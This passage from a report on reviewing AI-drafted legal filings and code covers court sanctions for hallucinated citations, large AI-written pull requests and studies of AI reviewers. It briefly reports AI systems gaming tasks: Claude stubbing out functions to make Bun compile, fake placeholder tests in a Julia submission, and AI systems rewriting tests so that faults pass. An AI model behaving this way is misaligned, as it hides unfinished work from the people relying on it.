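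Confidentiality makes it harder for law firms to share records of review. The software companies gave researchers anonymised records or let their own staff analyse them, and neither study required publishing any code. A law firm would have to protect its clients' secrets even from the researchers, and a useful study of memos that answer the wrong question would need the client's original request as well as the memo. Ashurst measured how long its own lawyers took and the quality of their work, but few firms seem to have published anything similar.

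Law also lacks a good equivalent of a failed build or a revert, since a court may reject a filing for reasons unrelated to its quality and faults in contracts can take years to show. Artificial Lawyer points out that saving time doesn't clearly increase income for firms that bill by the hour. These firms may therefore have less reason to measure the time they save.

Many firms keep successive versions of their documents. A firm could save the AI's draft and compare it with the version sent to the client, which would show how much reviewers changed and, with time sheets, roughly how long they took. If the draft was unchanged, the comparison would not show whether the lawyer had checked every line and found it correct or had never checked it.

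## Court cases and large code submissions

Law firms rarely publish how they review documents, but a judge who finds an invented case in a court filing can order the lawyer to explain who wrote the text and who checked it. Judges often describe the failed review step by step in the resulting orders. A very large pull request can also make software review practices public, because the contributor and the maintainers may argue openly about who will read it.

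### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has been collecting court decisions about AI hallucinations since April 2023. He had about 1,600 examples from 35 countries in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Vaquill, which sells legal data, put his total at 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States.

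Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material and discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. Readers can send him cases, and he calls the list a work in progress. Vaquill counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 for lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

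None of these numbers is an error rate. Calculating one would require the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI, which nobody knows, and the number of those that contained errors no court noticed. The rise could mean that lawyers use AI more, that judges and opponents now look for invented cases, or both. Counts of the known cases also differ. In early June, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's data, while Lexis had put a warning about hallucinated citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

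### Flycatcher: three rounds of AI review

In June 2025 the lawyer for Affable Avenue, one of several businesses that the toy company Flycatcher had sued over trademarks, asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the case. Judge Failla, in *Opinion and Order* (February 2026), found that 14 of the 60 cases in the lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer described under oath how he had prepared it:

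1. He looked for cases with Google, Google Scholar and vLex's research service.
2. He ran some of the arguments through vLex.
3. He ran the brief through Paxton AI to check the citations.
4. He ran it through AI again.

He said he had no time to visit a law library, where he could have used Westlaw or Lexis, and admitted that he had not fully cite-checked the brief himself. He suggested that the automated checks had introduced the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla did not believe this and concluded that AI had invented the cases and that he had never properly verified them.

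Because the judge rejected so much of his account, the case provides little evidence of how well AI citation checkers work. Nobody established what the three rounds consisted of, or whether any of the tools searched a complete collection of cases.

A lawyer for another defendant found most of the errors within two days. He counted at least 13 invented cases and eight real ones that did not contain the quotations attributed to them. He also noticed that the brief began with a three-page introduction and then largely repeated it under another heading, which anyone could have seen from the first few pages without looking up any cases.

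The false citations continued after the court warned Affable's lawyer. In his written explanation, he attributed a quotation to an earlier decision about AI hallucinations, but the words came from an article about that decision. He then filed a reply brief that was supposed to cite a ruling by New York's highest court on the state's law against deceptive business practices, but it instead cited two nonexistent federal decisions in a case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast*.

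To show that the case was real, he sent the court a screenshot of a search result for a case with almost the same name. That case existed under a different citation, but it concerned federal credit-reporting law. Failla wrote that citing a federal case from Washington in an argument about New York law should have given any reasonable lawyer pause. Searching for the name could have reassured a hurried cite-checker, but checking whether the case addressed the legal question would have exposed the mistake immediately.

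Failla entered a default judgment against Affable because of its lawyer's conduct, so the client lost the case. On 9 October 2026 she also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the errors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). The reporting lawyer had asked for $43,086.59, which is roughly 75 hours of work at his rate of $575 an hour, including work on the fee request itself. At five minutes each, Affable's lawyer could have checked all 60 citations in five hours.

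### Louisiana: a correction nobody read

Another lawyer used Claude to write a motion to keep evidence out of a personal injury case in Louisiana. A law clerk read the first draft and caught fabricated quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven more quotations that either did not appear in the original decisions or misrepresented them. On 18 May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of the motion, The Straits Times reports.

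The clerk's review worked, at least in part, but the process failed when the lawyer treated the corrected draft as if someone had already checked it. The report of the case does not establish whether Claude added the seven quotations while making corrections or the clerk missed them in the first draft. Rereading the new version against the sources would have caught them either way. Lijo's model does not account for this problem.

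A correction can also be too narrow. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the invented cases were removed from a filing, but the statements of law they had supposedly supported stayed in. Vaquill reports that the court rejected this as a correction and called it a cover-up. A cite-checker reading the new version would have found fewer false citations but no support for those statements.

### Illinois: several reviewers and no cite-check

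More people reviewed the brief that led to an Illinois order of December 2025. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes the case, in which a firm of about 440 lawyers was defending the Chicago Housing Authority. A partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to write part of a post-trial brief. She told the court she knew that AI could hallucinate but had not understood that it could invent cases. Other partners reviewed her work, as she had known they would.

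Lead counsel, who was responsible for the filing, said he did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. The firm's policy required any lawyer who used AI to review its output "meticulously", which left the checking to the person who had relied on ChatGPT. Having more reviewers did not help because none of them was assigned to open the cases.

The opposing lawyers then reported that one of the main cases did not exist. The firm apologised and said that an exhaustive investigation had traced the problem to one lawyer's unverified citation. Lead counsel argued that this was one bad citation among 58 cases. But the opposing lawyers later identified 14 instances of cases not supporting the point they were cited for, and found hallucinations in two earlier filings. If the 14 instances involved different cases in the same brief, about a quarter of its citations were wrong, compared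 with the 2% lead counsel had admitted.

The firm's internal investigation was a second review by people who knew that something was wrong, but it still appears to have missed most of the errors. Checking only whether the cited cases existed would produce this result, though Mondaq does not describe how the firm investigated. The court fined the firm $50,000 and one lawyer $10,000, and treated the misleading statements made after the errors were discovered as more serious than the original mistakes.

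### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

A checker can usually expose an invented case in about a minute, because a search of a legal database finds nothing under that name and citation. The checker has to compare both the name and the citation, because the numbers in a false citation can match a real case. Those in the false *Himmelstein* citation led to pages in two other cases, a criminal appeal and a dispute over pet-shop regulation.

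Databases have occasionally made this harder. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that first drew wide attention to the problem, the judge attached a copy of an invented decision to his opinion. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the full text of the invented decision, with working links, and removed it within a few days. UNC Law Library adds that both services have sometimes linked an invented case to a real one with the same citation.

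A false quotation from a real case takes a little longer to check, since the checker has to open the decision and search for the words. A real case cited for a point it does not support takes longest, because the checker has to read enough of the decision to understand what the court held.

Charlotin records these types of error for individual cases, but Vaquill's count of the whole database does not separate them, so the available figures come from single cases.

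| Case | Invented cases | False quotations from real cases | Real cases misdescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (Charlotin's count) | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| *Flycatcher*, first brief | 14 | 8 | No count |
| Illinois | 1 | 14, both kinds together | |
| Louisiana | None reported | 7, both kinds together | |

About three fifths of these errors concern real cases. This share is only a rough guide, since the table mixes counts of cases with counts of quotations, and four well-known disputes are not a sample of all filings. Court orders may also understate the share, because an opponent can find an invented case without knowing much about the subject but has to read a real one closely to see that a brief misdescribes it.

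Experienced lawyers can make this kind of error too. In March 2026, a federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience announced his resignation after filing an AI-drafted brief. The National Law Review reports that the brief contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented court decisions.

### OCaml: 13,000 lines that nobody had asked for

The large change to OCaml whose contributor hadn't questioned one of the AI's decisions never got a full review. It was meant to let programmers pause a compiled OCaml program on a Mac and inspect what it was doing. The contributor described it in a thread on the OCaml forum, *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*. Claude wrote most of the code, ChatGPT reviewed it and Claude addressed the objections. The contributor directed this process for several days and said that they could follow how the code worked, that it was well written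 and that it passed all the tests. A later thread, *Rejecting AI-generated code*, gives a maintainer's general complaints about such work.

The maintainers declined it. *Rejecting AI-generated code* does not discuss the reasons, but 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* lists concerns about copyright, a shortage of reviewers and a poor fit with the project's practices. In the original thread, another developer replied that the change looked largely like a copy of work in OxCaml, a separate version of OCaml, with the same features missing. The contributor answered that an AI analysis had found substantial differences. The developer also pointed out that people were already working on bringing the OxCaml feature into OCaml, which would take time because that change was large too.

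The contributor quotes a remark from the project that its developers had known for years that the feature was possible. The difficulty was finding a way to build it that the maintainers agreed they had the capacity to maintain. Seen this way, the pull request was a kind of answer to the wrong question, because it showed that the feature could work, which the developers already knew, but left the maintainers' problem unsolved. Neither passing tests nor a line-by-line review could settle that problem.

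The contributor acknowledged that maintainers on several projects wanted a thorough discussion before anyone wrote code, but found AI most efficient when it could start from a short instruction. An early discussion would have let the maintainers check quickly whether the work addressed the right question, because they could have raised the overlap with OxCaml before there were 13,000 lines to consider.

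A maintainer of StaticCompiler.jl, a package for the Julia programming language, closed another AI-written submission for a more basic reason. In *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, the maintainer described it as 20,000 lines of unreviewed code with fake tests and invited the contributor to send separate, smaller changes. The contributor admitted forgetting to ask the AI at the end whether it had taken shortcuts or left tests as empty placeholders.

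Large submissions can also change during review. In *Rejecting AI-generated code*, the maintainer describes a contributor who completely reworked a pull request's history partway through, so the maintainer had to start again. As in the Louisiana case, approval of an earlier version was no longer much evidence that the new one was acceptable.

### Bun: a million lines in 11 days

Whether people can check a change depends on more than its size. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, had 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate all of it into another language, Rust, in 11 days in May. The change added just over a million lines, almost 80 times as many as the OCaml submission. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so this is an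 interested party's account.

The change was much easier to check because the new program had to behave like the old one, which served as a specification that existed before the AI wrote anything. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, and could run unchanged on either version. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests and he confirmed they were running before he merged the change.

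He also kept each translated file close to the original so that a reader could compare the two side by side. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each change, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewing copies saw the changes without the first copy's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. They caught, for example, code that looked plausible and compiled but would have released the same memory twice.

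Claude still sometimes solved an easier problem than the one Sumner intended. When he asked it to get all the parts of the program to compile, it began replacing functions that did not compile with empty ones. This met the request as worded but would have left Bun unable to work. Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

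No person could have read a million lines carefully in that time. Sumner says he read a lot of the code himself and otherwise checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences, but he does not say what share he read. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely concludes that a similar project needs an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests and a large budget. Bun's translation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

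### What turned up after the merge

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 *regressions* (things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one), and his team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One bug involved an *assertion*, a line that checks whether something is true while the program runs. In Zig, Bun always ran the instructions inside this assertion. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that is left out of the copy users receive. This also removed an instruction that added a file to a list Bun needed for reloading web pages, so the feature worked in the programmers' test copies but sometimes failed for users. A reviewer comparing the two lines would have had to know about this difference between the languages to notice the bug.

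Another regression was easier to see. Claude had used a value of 64 where the original used up to 2,048, with a comment describing it as a stand-in. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the limit. A reader should have noticed the comment, but neither the AI reviewers nor the tests caught the mistake.

The 19 regressions are an early count, from when users could get the Rust version only as a preview or inside other products, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the Rust version was already in wide use. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the general release on 20 August. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 list 202 fixed issues, but these can't simply be added to the 19, since updates also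 repair faults that predate the translation.

The new version also fixed bugs, and Sumner lists 128 that occur in the last Zig version but not in Bun 1.4. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, found that the Rust version behaved better under the company's own conditions. Prisma added that people still needed to review the translated code and rework parts of it in pieces small enough to reason about. The merge therefore came before some of the human review that a smaller change would normally receive first.

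### Errors and reviews that leave no trace

UNC Law Library points out that court decisions reveal only the errors that someone caught and a court reported. Other lawyers in the dispute caught the errors in *Flycatcher* and the Illinois case, and the judge caught them in the Louisiana case. A contract or a memo to a client may have no such reader. If the client finds an error, the firm may settle the matter privately.

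Successful reviews are just as hard to find. The Louisiana clerk's discovery became public only because the lawyer failed to read the corrected motion and remove the seven quotations. If he had, there would have been no order, and nobody outside the office would have known that Claude had written the draft. Court orders therefore can't show whether a clerk's check or an AI citation checker usually works.

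Charlotin's database is especially unlikely to include answers to the wrong question. Some entries do involve out-of-date advice, but a judge who reads an accurate account of irrelevant law can reject the argument without asking whether AI wrote it. Software errors can go unrecorded too. The Bun regressions that Sumner describes in detail had visible symptoms, such as a crash, an error message or a stray letter after a package name. The translated code could still contain a function that silently returns a slightly wrong result in a case the tests did not cover.

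## Review procedures and how they have been tested

A team can use procedures to prevent or catch errors at several points in a job, starting before the AI system writes anything. Researchers have tested some of these procedures much more thoroughly than others.

### Writing down the question before drafting

The person who sets a task can prevent some answers to the wrong question by writing a short specification first. For a legal memo, the specification includes the question, the client's facts, the state whose law applies and the relevant date. For code, it includes the software version and the behaviour the user needs. For a security questionnaire, it includes the customer's exact wording and the name of the control. Each specification also includes an *acceptance test*, a condition the finished work must meet. For example, an answer about departing employees' access must give a number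 of hours.

This usually takes a few minutes. It takes longer if the person discovers they aren't sure what they want, but in that case the AI system would have had to guess.

The most direct evidence comes from three small experiments that Zietsman (2026) published in March. Each experiment used five functions (short pieces of a program that do one job), with one planted bug per function. AI reviewers examined every function five times without a specification. Zietsman also ran prewritten tests that described the correct behaviour.

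In the first experiment the bugs were textbook mistakes, and Claude found all of them every time. In the second, the code broke a professional convention. Claude always caught an insurance calculation that assumed every year has 365 days, but it never caught the wrong method for estimating an interest rate between two known rates. In all five reviews of that function, it raised a doubt about the order of the data instead and concluded that the code was correct.

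The third experiment used four tools. One of them, Amazon Q, also runs on a Claude model. The table shows how many times out of five each tool caught the bug.

| What the code got wrong | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When a "gas day" begins in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical code can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
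| The check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The aircraft code swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. Claude presented the swapped figures as the real aviation rules in all five reviews.

The tests written in advance caught all 15 bugs. But each test targeted a bug whose location Zietsman already knew, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary specifications, which people write without knowing what will go wrong. Zietsman also chose the bugs to test the theory, so the detection rates don't measure how often AI reviewers miss mistakes in normal work.

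The second experiment also shows that a specification can be very short. In its first version, the description at the top of each function happened to give the correct convention, so the reviewer could compare the code with it. Zietsman had to remove the sentences stating the convention and start again.

### Why a second AI system can share the misreading

An AI reviewer that sees only the code can judge whether it is consistent, but not whether it does what the manager wanted. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, and the manager asks an AI system for code that rejects returns "after 30 days". The system writes code that counts from the order date, and tests that do the same. A second AI system finds that the code and the tests agree. It may also interpret "after 30 days" as counting from the order date, because it learned from much the same text as the first system.

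A reviewer helps most when it tends to miss different things than the drafting system does. If each misreads 10% of requests for unrelated reasons, they will both misread the same request only about 1% of the time. If they misread the same 10%, the review will catch none of these errors.

Zietsman argues that an AI reviewer from a different company reduces this overlap, as Gemini did with the fuel reserves, but can't supply a rule that neither system has. No AI system could have learned the shop's returns policy from public text. The reviewer needs the policy, or at least the relevant sentence.

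### Limiting length before drafting

The same instruction can set a limit on length. A lawyer might ask for five pages with no more than ten authorities, and a programmer might ask for one change per pull request. The limit reduces the number of statements or lines someone has to check. However, a short memo may leave out an argument the client needed, and a reviewer who sees a large change in pieces may miss a fault in how the pieces fit together.

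In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) recommends telling AI systems to make small changes and cites two findings. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring programmers' work, found that AI-written pull requests were 51% larger on average. A study of 33,707 AI-written pull requests found that about 28% merged almost immediately, and that patch size and file type helped predict which ones would need a lot of review.

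Neither finding shows that splitting a large change helps reviewers find more errors, since small changes may merge quickly only because the tasks were easy. The argument for limiting the size of a change is therefore based mainly on calculations of how long checking takes.

### Checking the question first

The reviewer compares the draft with the specification before opening any citation or reading any code closely. With the rates assumed in the extension of Lijo's example, two minutes spent on this comparison saved more than nine minutes of later work. A reviewer who spends 200 minutes checking forty citations before noticing that the memo wrongly applies California law has wasted most of that time.

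For code, the reviewer runs the acceptance test on the old program, where it should fail, and then on the new one, where it should pass. Osmani also advises reviewers to refuse a pull request until its author states its purpose and provides the test results and proof that someone has run the code. That statement should come from a person or from the original request, because an AI that has misread the task can clearly explain the wrong purpose.

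No trial seems to have compared reviewers who checked the question first with reviewers who checked the statements first. The advice about which to check first is based on judgement and on the model's arithmetic.

### What citations and stated confidence save

Linking each claim to the exact passage it relies on makes the statement check faster. In the earlier trials with law students, highlighted passages saved time without a measured loss of quality. An AI system can also give its confidence in each claim, so the reviewer can check the least certain ones first.

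Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, an independent preprint from July, estimated how much checking this could save. The estimate covers six kinds of document work from regulated finance:

- copying twelve set details from a fund's terms
- comparing names with a reference list
- reconciling an account with its transactions
- classifying a client under EU investment rules
- summarising a long filing
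- comparing the fees and terms of four funds

Four AI models did each task in three ways, for a total of 72 configurations. In the plain version, the model only did the task. In the second, it also cited a source and gave a confidence level for each part of its answer. In the third, it did all of this, then reread its answer against the source and corrected any errors.

Ahuja applied two standards. A configuration cleared the *demonstration bar* if it got one case right once, which is roughly what managers see when someone shows them a new tool. To clear the *production bar*, it had to meet all of these conditions that applied to the task:

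- at least 99% of its answers were correct over all cases and repeats
- it gave the same answer when asked again
- at least 95% of the passages it cited were in the source
- its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones reasonably well

Fifty-seven configurations met the standard for demonstration, but only 32 met the standard for production. One model was right about half the time when judging whether an account balanced, so a single demonstration of that question had an even chance of looking successful.

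Ahuja then calculated the *review burden*, the share of output that a person must still inspect to keep errors below a set limit, here 1% of all answers. Ahuja used half the cases to choose a confidence level above which the reviewer could skip an answer, then applied that level to the other half.

| Version | Correct answers | Review burden | Stayed within the error limit | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
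| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| The same, with self-checking | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The plain version had a burden of 100% because it gave no confidence levels, which left the reviewer with no basis for skipping anything. The figure doesn't mean that its answers were worse. It always stayed within the error limit because the reviewer checked everything.

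Ahuja's abstract describes self-checking as the only version that failed to keep errors within the limit, but citations and confidence without self-checking also failed in three of 20 configurations. Self-checking still looks doubtful. The level chosen in advance called for a reviewer to inspect only 44% of its output, but in hindsight about 47% was needed, which suggests that the reviewer would have skipped too much.

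No people took part. The calculation assumes that a reviewer corrects every error in the answers they inspect, and the experiments with planted errors give good reason to doubt this. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 52 of them wrong, and the reviewer skips ten of the wrong ones. If the reviewer catches 80% of the other 42, about eight more errors remain, and the final error rate is 1.8% instead of 1%.

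The confidence levels were also only moderately informative. Ahuja scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The averages were 0.63 and 0.65, below Ahuja's own minimum of 0.70 for production use. The score was 0.52 for summaries of real filings, so a reviewer who skipped the confident claims in those summaries would have been choosing almost at random which claims to check.

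Reviewers also need to check the links, because in the version with citations and confidence, about 7% of the cited passages on average did not appear in the document. The test checked only whether the passage was there, so a genuine sentence about the wrong period or the wrong kind of fee would have passed. Confidence is unlikely to help with such errors, because it can be high even when the system has misread the question.

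A computer program generated most of the documents in four of the tasks, and these were tidier than real ones. The production bar also reflects one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs. The 49% figure is best treated as a sign that stated confidence can reduce checking, not as the share a law firm could safely adopt.

### Matching the check to the stakes

A confident answer may still deserve a full check if a mistake would be serious. Osmani suggests that a settings change might need only an automatic check and a quick look, while a change to payment code should get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security review and a human reviewer who is responsible for that part of the system. This agrees with Lijo's model, in which a more serious error justifies a longer check. However, someone has to sort the work first and can get it wrong, because even a one-line settings change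 can take a whole website offline.

Jarmak recommends giving each check to the simplest method that can do it. For example, a program can confirm that a cited case exists, which leaves the lawyer more time to decide whether the case supports the argument.

For code, Osmani advises reading changes to the tests first. An AI system may change how a program behaves and then rewrite the tests to expect the new behaviour, so that a fault passes. Osmani also recommends *mutation testing*, in which a tool deliberately breaks lines of code to check whether the tests fail. This can show that a test is too weak, but not that it checks for the right behaviour.

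### AI reviewers on patches that pass the tests

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI reviewers on repairs that look right but may not be. They chose 90 AI-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites, all of which had passed a public benchmark's tests. Of these, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct according to a stricter set of tests and the researchers' own rules.

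In November 2026, three Claude models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high *effort*, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The reviewers had the description of the original problem and could read the code and run their own tests. They couldn't go online or see the official fix.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected, low / medium / high |
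|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 / 2 / 2 of 35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 2 / 3 / 3 of 35 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 2 / 7 / 4 of 35 |

Each model accepted fewer wrong patches at higher effort, but still accepted at least 45% of them at every setting. Shen and colleagues calculate that about 167 of every 1,000 Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. At that rate, Opus at medium effort would reject about 88 of the 167 wrong patches, along with about 48 correct ones. Correct patches would make up 91% of those it accepted, up from 83% of those it received.

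Across all nine settings, the AI reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times. In 111 of these reviews, they described the defect in their comments but approved the patch anyway. In another 106, they raised no concern. A programmer who looks only at the verdict would miss the 111 warnings, and reading the comments on approved changes takes little time.

Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the problem description may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked for. The description clearly required it for only six, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted just one of those. This fits Zietsman's argument that a reviewer needs a clear requirement, but six patches are too few to establish the argument, and an AI model classified the patches.

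Remembering the official repair did not seem to help Opus review patches. It accepted 71% of wrong patches when it appeared to rely on that memory and 46% otherwise. It may have compared the patches with the remembered repair instead of the problem, although those patches could also have been harder to judge.

Shen and colleagues corrected 11 of the 90 labels after the reviews, but their main conclusions about each model were the same with the original labels. Only the tests with Opus followed a plan registered in advance. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, which makes an AI review system, so the high rate of wrong approvals does not help their company.

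More elaborate instructions may not improve an AI reviewer. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) compared a structured review procedure with a plain request to find defects. In the first experiment, the structured procedure fully identified two of eight known defects and the plain request identified none. When Kwon repeated the comparison in separate sessions, the structured procedure scored 6 of 24 and the plain request scored 5 of 24. In a later test of 184 runs, the structured procedure did no better than a one-sentence prompt, and the choice of model mattered more.

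In the first experiment, both kinds of AI review missed three defects that a human reviewer had found in a document, including a section that broke off partway through. But the list of known defects consisted of that reviewer's findings, so the reviewer could not have missed any defect on it.

Asking for a second review may not add much either. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) had AI systems review eight pieces of code three times each, with a second pass after the first. The second pass kept everything the first had found and added two findings in one version of the procedure and three in another. All the additions were in a single piece of code, so they could easily be due to chance.

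Using different tools may be more productive. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places that the tools flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool and none by all four. A team that uses one tool will therefore see only part of what the others would report. But the lack of overlap doesn't show how many of the reports were correct, and false alarms would also tend to differ between tools.

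Jarmak distinguishes advisory reviews, which may object to a change without stopping it, from gates that block it. The Django results suggest treating an AI reviewer's approvals and rejections differently. Approval by Opus is weak evidence that a patch is correct. But Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at each setting, so its rejection is a good reason for a person to look at the patch.

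### Auditing a sample

A team can find out what the ordinary review misses by having someone recheck a random sample of finished work. The second reviewer needs the original request and shouldn't know what the first reviewer concluded. For control mappings, the sample should include some pairs of similar controls, since a good overall score can hide confusion between them.

A small sample can reveal a serious problem but can't justify dropping a check. If a firm writes 200 memos a year, audits 20 of them and finds no defects, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of its memos have a defect.

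A team that uses AI reviewers should also audit the comments they discard. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon points out that a review tool can appear more accurate by dropping doubtful findings, and nobody will know how many of those were real. A programmer loses a few seconds to a mistaken comment, but the program can be left with a fault if the tool deletes a correct one.

The auditor can also be wrong. One of Ahuja's reference answers treated a client as large enough for a certain legal category, although the client's figures fell below every threshold. The scoring program marked two models wrong for giving the right answer, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the reference answer. All the automatic checks passed, and Ahuja found the error only by investigating a result that seemed implausible.

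### What professional and project rules require

Courts have been most specific about citations. In March 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit punished two lawyers for briefs with more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee*, Judge Bush (2026) quoted a California court's statement that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified".

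LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that each lawyer had to pay $15,000 and that they had to cover the other side's legal fees for the appeal and twice its costs. It adds that the court did not expressly find that AI had produced the false citations. A lawyer therefore has the same duty whether a citation came from AI, an old brief or a colleague.

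The standard amounts to a thorough statement check. Bush also criticised citations to real cases that did not discuss the point at issue. Reading every citation would have exposed those errors, but not all the other errors. One brief argued that the lower court had imposed penalties without warning, when the city had asked for them in a motion. A reviewer had to open the case record to discover this.

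Before imposing the penalties, the court ordered the lawyers to provide a copy of every authority they cited, with the quoted passages highlighted. It also asked who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. The lawyers challenged the order instead of answering. A lawyer who saves the linked passages during review could answer most of these questions quickly.

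According to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*, the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 calls for human oversight and fact-checking. It permits less verification when previous tests give a reasonable basis for relying on an AI tool. A firm might therefore check only a sample of AI summaries of several hundred contracts after testing the tool on similar ones. It could not use the same reasoning to leave a citation unread in a Sixth Circuit brief, however confident the tool's output seemed.

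George Cardona, chief trial counsel of the State Bar of California, told Straight Arrow News that lawyers must verify AI output "including analysis and citations". Checking the analysis should reveal if a memo applies the wrong state's law. But his comment is not a rule, and none of these standards requires a separate check that the work answers the question asked. Although answering the wrong question could breach a lawyer's general duty of competence, a firm could follow all of the specific guidance on citations without anyone comparing the memo with the client's request.

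Software projects set their own conditions. In the disputes described earlier, maintainers wanted a discussion before anyone wrote a large change, asked for smaller submissions and demanded explanations. Osmani adds that whoever merges a change should be responsible for it. Of these conditions, discussion before coding is the closest to a required check that the work addresses the right question, because maintainers can point out that a change solves the wrong problem before anyone writes it. But it protects only projects whose maintainers insist on it, and many contributors find it slower than asking an AI system for the code.

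### A review plan in minutes

The two plans below are illustrations. The times in them are assumptions and could easily double if the reviewer doesn't know the subject. The first plan is for a 20-page legal memo with 30 citations.

| Step | Minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the question, facts, state, date and acceptance test | 10 | Some evidence, from small experiments with code |
| Compare the draft's conclusion and authorities with that note | 5 | Judgement, supported by a model |
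| Open each cited authority at the linked passage, 5 minutes each | 150 | Evidence, from court cases and trials of highlighting |
| Read the memo for reasoning and omissions, 2 minutes a page | 40 | Judgement |
| Check every corrected passage again | 10 | Some evidence, from court cases |
| Have a second lawyer repeat the review for one memo in ten | 20 on average | Judgement about how often |
| Total | 235 | |

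Checking the citations takes almost two thirds of the time. If the lawyer had asked for ten pages and 15 citations, the review would take 95 minutes less. Dropping the specification, the question check, the second look at corrections and the audit would save only 45 minutes in total. Using stated confidence to skip half of the citations would save 75 minutes, but Ahuja's evidence for doing so comes from financial documents, and the lawyer would have to read those citations anyway before using them in court.

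The second plan is for a 600-line change to an online shop. The change has 150 lines of tests, 100 lines that handle payments and 350 lines of ordinary code.

| Step | Minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the required behaviour, write an acceptance test and confirm that the old code fails it | 15 | Some evidence, from small experiments |
| Read the statement of purpose and run the acceptance test on the new code | 5 | Judgement, supported by a model |
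| Ask the author to separate any unrelated changes | 5 | Judgement |
| Read the changes to the tests | 15 | Judgement, supported by reports of AI systems altering tests |
| Read the AI reviewer's comments, even if it approved the change | 5 | Evidence, from the Django experiment |
| Read the payment code closely | 20 | Judgement, supported by a model |
| Read the ordinary code | 25 | Judgement |
| Check corrections and run all the tests again | 10 | Judgement, supported by individual cases |
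| Have a second programmer repeat the reading for one change in ten | 6 on average | Judgement about how often |
| Total | 106 | |

A team short of time could start by spending less of it reading ordinary code, because the tests and the AI reviewer should catch some of the same faults. Skipping the first two steps would save 20 minutes, but the reviewer would then have only the author's and the AI system's account of what the change was supposed to do.
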